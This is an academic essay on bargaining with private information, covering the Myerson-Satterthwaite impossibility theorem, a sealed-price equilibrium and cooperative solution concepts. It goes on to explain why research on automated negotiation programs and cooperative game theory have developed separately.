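*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that private information can make it impossible to guarantee efficient trade. A seller owns one object that costs it $c$ to give up, and a buyer values the object at $v$. Each knows only its own number. Trade is efficient if it happens whenever $v$ is greater than $c$. Suppose that the two numbers are independent, that their possible ranges overlap and have no gaps, that either party can refuse to take part, and that nobody outside subsidises the deal. Then no protocol has an equilibrium in which trade is always efficient.

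The revelation principle allows a single theorem to cover every protocol. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their numbers in private, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original play would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study mediators to whom both parties tell the truth.

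Suppose the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to get honest reports is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report then affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie, and trade happens whenever the value exceeds the cost. But if $v=0.8$ and $c=0.3$, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so the mediator has to cover the difference of 0.5. On average the mediator loses 1/6 per negotiation, which is also the average gain from efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other scheme that secures all these trades needs a smaller subsidy.

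Without a subsidy, the parties must forgo some trades. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, by Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), analyses a simple protocol in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the parties submit

$$\text{buyer: } \tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac{1}{12},\qquad \text{seller: } \tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac{1}{4}.$$

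To see why the buyer's price is a best reply, note that the seller's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its price $b$ slightly, it wins some extra trades, each worth $v-b$. It also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to $b-\tfrac14$. The two effects balance when

$$v-b=\tfrac12\left(b-\tfrac14\right),$$

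which gives the buyer's formula. The seller's follows in the same way.

The buyer's price exceeds the seller's only if $v$ is greater than $c$ by at least 1/4. With $v=0.8$ and $c=0.4$ they trade at about 0.57. With $v=0.6$ and $c=0.4$ the buyer submits 0.48 and the seller 0.52, and they lose a gain of 0.2. Overall they miss about 44% of the trades that would benefit both. These are the least valuable ones, so the average gain is still

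$$\int_{1/4}^{1}d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d=\frac{9}{64},$$

where $d$ is the difference between value and cost and $1-d$ is its density. That is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any other voluntary protocol does better in this case.

Two good programs can fail to reach a deal that would have helped both without either making a mistake. A tournament organiser who judges programs by how far their results are from the Pareto-optimal outcomes may be using a standard that no protocol could meet.

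The theorem has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 captures the only worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop the assumption that money simply adds to or subtracts from utility. They find that efficient trade is often possible without it, provided private information doesn't affect the parties' utilities too strongly. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) extend the original setting to two assets, with three private numbers for each party.

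### What remains of the knowledge argument

Cooperative theorists have adapted to this result by redefining efficiency. They compare an agreement only with others that the parties could reach while reporting honestly. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derives his solution for this setting from three axioms. One is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Another, the random-dictatorship axiom, requires roughly that if tossing a coin to decide who dictates the terms would be efficient, the result should count as a solution. If nobody has private information, Myerson's solution reduces to Nash's.

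Myerson also describes his solutions as fair and efficient when measured in "virtual" utilities, which adjust the real ones for the temptation to lie. In the sealed-price example, the adjustment raises the seller's cost by a third, to $\tfrac43c$, and lowers the buyer's value by a third of its distance from 1, to $\tfrac43v-\tfrac13$. The adjusted value then exceeds the adjusted cost exactly when $v$ exceeds $c$ by more than 1/4, which is the rule for trading in that example.

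Private information makes it harder to define what a coalition can achieve. Suppose haulage companies 1 and 2 would save 10 by sharing a depot if company 2's order book is full and 6 if it isn't. The two cases are equally likely, and only company 2 knows which is true. Company 1 therefore expects the pair to save 8, while company 2 knows whether they would save 10 or 6. Forges and Serrano point out that a coalition's feasible payoffs depend on how much its members tell each other, so a single characteristic function may no longer exist.

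In *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy*, Wilson (1978) proposed definitions of the core that depend on communication. In the coarse core, a coalition can object to an agreement only on the basis of what is common knowledge among its members. In the fine core, its members can pool their information first. According to Forges and Serrano, Wilson proved that the coarse core is never empty in his setting, but also found examples in which the fine core is empty. Sharing information can be harmful because it destroys insurance. Two companies might agree to share the cost of next month's breakdowns, but if they first compare inspection reports, the company whose lorries are in good condition will back out.

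All these models assume that the players know the probabilities of each other's types. De Clippel and colleagues allow the two sides to hold different probabilities, but each side still needs some. A negotiating program often has no reliable probabilities. The non-cooperative models have the same weakness. The buyer's formula of $\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$ is right only for costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a seller who uses the matching formula. The lack of reliable probabilities is therefore a good explanation of why designers turned to rules of thumb, but it doesn't explain well why they feel closer to one branch of game theory than to the other.

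Forges and Serrano concede that the axiomatic approach has so far produced much less clear conclusions when the negotiators have private information, even in the simpler settings. A designer looking for a standard cooperative solution to this problem would find several candidates but no agreement on which to use.

### Process and outcome

Cooperative theorists mostly study which agreement the parties reach, while designers of negotiating programs mostly study how to reach one. Fatima and colleagues use this difference to divide the game-theoretic analysis of negotiation into an axiomatic approach and a strategic one. But they present the two as ways of studying the same thing, and the Nash program connects them, so the difference in questions isn't enough to explain why the literatures stay apart.

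The two literatures can still stay apart, particularly if researchers also simplify the problem in different ways. De Clippel and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the missing citations in economics. Most non-cooperative researchers had their players bargain over a price or a quantity. The early axiomatic papers had them bargain over a mechanism, meaning a rule that fixes the outcome for every combination of reports. A result about one kind of bargaining was not much use to someone studying the other.

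The characteristic function made the same problem worse for coalitions. According to *Further open problems in cooperative games*, von Neumann and Morgenstern could convert a game with explicit strategies into a characteristic function, but could convert back only if the players' payoffs always had the same total. Researchers therefore developed the theory of characteristic functions separately and neglected the players' strategic choices. In the depot game, for example, three procedures shared one characteristic function, so the function alone cannot distinguish them.

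More recently, cooperative theorists have had to put some of the negotiation process back into their models. Forges and Serrano describe Serrano and Vohra's (2007) definition of the core, which includes a small negotiation. A mediator plans a deal that would replace the current agreement for some coalition. The players privately report their types, the mediator invites the ones the plan calls for, and each invited player privately accepts or refuses. The deal goes ahead only if everyone invited accepts. An agreement is in the core if no such plan has an equilibrium in which the players ever accept. This procedure settles how much information a coalition shares, because a player who accepts an invitation reveals that its type benefits from the deal.

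Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also mixes the two approaches. Its proof uses equilibrium, a non-cooperative idea, but its conclusion is about which outcomes are feasible, and a cooperative model starts from the feasible outcomes. So the distinction between process and outcome doesn't divide the subject cleanly, though it does explain what people in each field work on. A designer has to write code that produces the next offer, and can't get that code from a theorem that deliberately leaves out the offers.

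### Two parties or many

Most early work on automated negotiation was about two parties, while coalitions matter only with three or more. With two parties, the core is just the set of outcomes that are individually rational and Pareto optimal. The Shapley value divides the gain equally, and so does Nash's solution if both parties' utilities are linear in money. A researcher who studies only two-party cases would learn little from the rest of coalition theory.

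The number of parties can't explain why the fields are separate, because Nash's solution is a cooperative theory for two parties. If it did, the fields would also merge as soon as a third party joined, and they have done so only in part. Goradia defined his negotiation problem as a characteristic-function game, and Bachrach and colleagues compared their learning agents with the Shapley value. But the competition's unanimity rule made coalitions irrelevant to its multi-party contests, and Fatima and colleagues organised their multi-party chapter around protocols.

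The rule about who must agree shapes a negotiation more than the number of parties does. When every deal needs everyone's consent, a negotiation among ten agents resembles one between two. When a subset can sign without the rest, designers face the same questions as coalition theorists, even if they haven't read the coalition literature.

### One client or the whole group

A program negotiates for one client against opponents whose strategies it doesn't know. The client wants the program to do well against whatever those opponents actually do. A bargaining solution, by contrast, is a rule for all the parties to a negotiation.

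People who advise human negotiators reached a similar position before most designers of negotiating programs did. Howard Raiffa, who had co-written one of the first textbooks on game theory, recommended in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) giving one party the best possible advice while describing as realistically as possible how the others are likely to behave. Researchers call this approach negotiation analysis. *Negotiation Analysis* (Sebenius, 1992) reviews the approach and explains that, unlike standard game theory, it doesn't assume that everyone is fully rational or that everyone knows the rules and possibilities of the game. The analyst uses the client's own probabilities for what the other side will do instead of an equilibrium.

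This changes the advice in the sealed-price protocol. A buyer that values the object at 0.6 submits 0.48 in the equilibrium above. If the seller names its true cost, the buyer does better to submit 0.4. If the seller always asks for 0.55, the buyer should submit 0.55 and gain 0.05, since submitting 0.48 would gain it nothing. If the buyer thinks these two kinds of seller are equally likely, it can compare the two prices without calculating an equilibrium. Submitting 0.55 gives it an average gain of about 0.077, against 0.06 for submitting 0.4.

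The two purposes also lead to different standards of proof. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem holds even for protocols that nobody has invented yet, but a buyer's program can't use it to decide what to submit against a particular seller. A tournament can show that one program beats 18 others, but the ranking may change when a new program enters. Someone trained to value one kind of evidence may find the other unconvincing, as journal and conference reviewers presumably do.

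Non-cooperative theorists don't advise a single client either. They look for strategies that are best replies to each other, and such a strategy helps a client only if the opponent also plays the matching strategy. Advising a single client therefore sets automated negotiation apart from both branches. Designers still find non-cooperative models easier to borrow from, because those models at least contain offers, deadlines and opponents.

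A marketplace operator who chooses a protocol is responsible for the whole group rather than one client, and so, in a way, are the organisers of a tournament. If a difference in purpose keeps the literatures apart, these people should use cooperative theory more than the designers of individual programs do, and they do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein ranked protocols by the product of the agents' utilities, and the competition's researchers measure distances from the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. This explanation is therefore better supported than any of the other reasons.

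### How the history turned out

The separation comes partly from the order of events. Graciani (2023), in *Adding a "Non-" in Cooperative Game Theory*, traced it through the game theory textbooks published since 1944. Textbook writers in the 1950s concentrated on two-person games and tended to confuse Nash's equilibrium with von Neumann's minimax theorem, the central result about two players with opposed interests.

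By the late 1960s, interest had moved to games with many players. Nash had defined his equilibrium for any number of players, but Graciani finds that mathematicians still favored cooperative games because they offered more interesting problems. Non-cooperative games became popular only in the 1970s, when economists began to apply them to competition among a few large firms.

Textbook authors first presented the core as a tool for finding von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, and later as a solution in its own right. Its greatest success was in the theory of markets. In a large enough economy, the core shrinks to the outcomes of price competition, much as the single buyer in the earlier example got the whole gain because two suppliers competed for its order. But according to Graciani, economists stopped seeing those market models as game theory. In the study of individual industries, where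 the core still looked like game theory, it produced no remarkable results. Modern textbook authors cover it in the last chapters, if they include it at all.

Graciani thinks most economics graduate students now probably finish their game theory training without learning about the cooperative branch. For them, "the non-cooperative game theory of Nash *is* game theory". A computer scientist who opened a standard economics textbook in the 1990s to learn about bargaining would have got the same impression.

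Automated negotiation also has roots outside economics. In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence wanted several computers to solve one problem together. Reid Smith's contract net protocol (1980) let one machine announce a task and others bid for it, but all the machines served the same goal. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) dropped the assumption that agents help each other whenever asked, and used game theory to study what selfish agents would agree to. Researchers who were used to "cooperative" meaning "sharing a goal" may have thought cooperative game theory was the wrong theory for selfish agents. This is a guess, but the confusion is common enough that researchers still warn against it.

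History explains when the gap arose better than why it has lasted. Computer scientists took up cooperative theory in earnest once they wanted to study coalitions, and some of them also wrote on negotiation. If unfamiliarity had been the main obstacle, these researchers would have removed it.

### Differences of subject and differences of habit

One way to rank the reasons is to ask whether the gap would close if each difference were removed. Purpose ranks first by this test. If a client wanted its program to look after everyone's interests, the program could disclose its utilities and ask for the Nash solution, and its designer would need cooperative theory from the start. The two groups do have different aims, but this reason applies only to the designers of individual programs.

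The second reason the two literatures stay apart is that one studies the negotiation process and the other studies its outcome. Suppose a marketplace replaced the exchange of offers with a trustworthy mediator who applied a published rule. Much of the research on concessions and deadlines would no longer be useful there, and the main problem would be choosing the rule. But the companies would still have to decide what to report to the mediator, so some strategic questions would remain.

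Private information ranks third among the differences in subject, because a program that could see both columns of the table would still need a strategy. The number of parties ranks last, because adding more would change even less, as the unanimity rule shows.

History, subject codes, workshops and handbook chapters also keep the two literatures apart, but these are matters of habit. The habits save effort as long as the two groups have different problems. They create extra work where the problems are the same, most clearly in multi-party protocols that let any subset of the parties sign a deal. For three interchangeable companies, a designer can use the condition for a non-empty core to check in one line whether a full agreement could withstand a rival offer from two of them. A designer who has read only the negotiation literature might need thousands of simulated talks to notice that the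 agreements keep breaking down.
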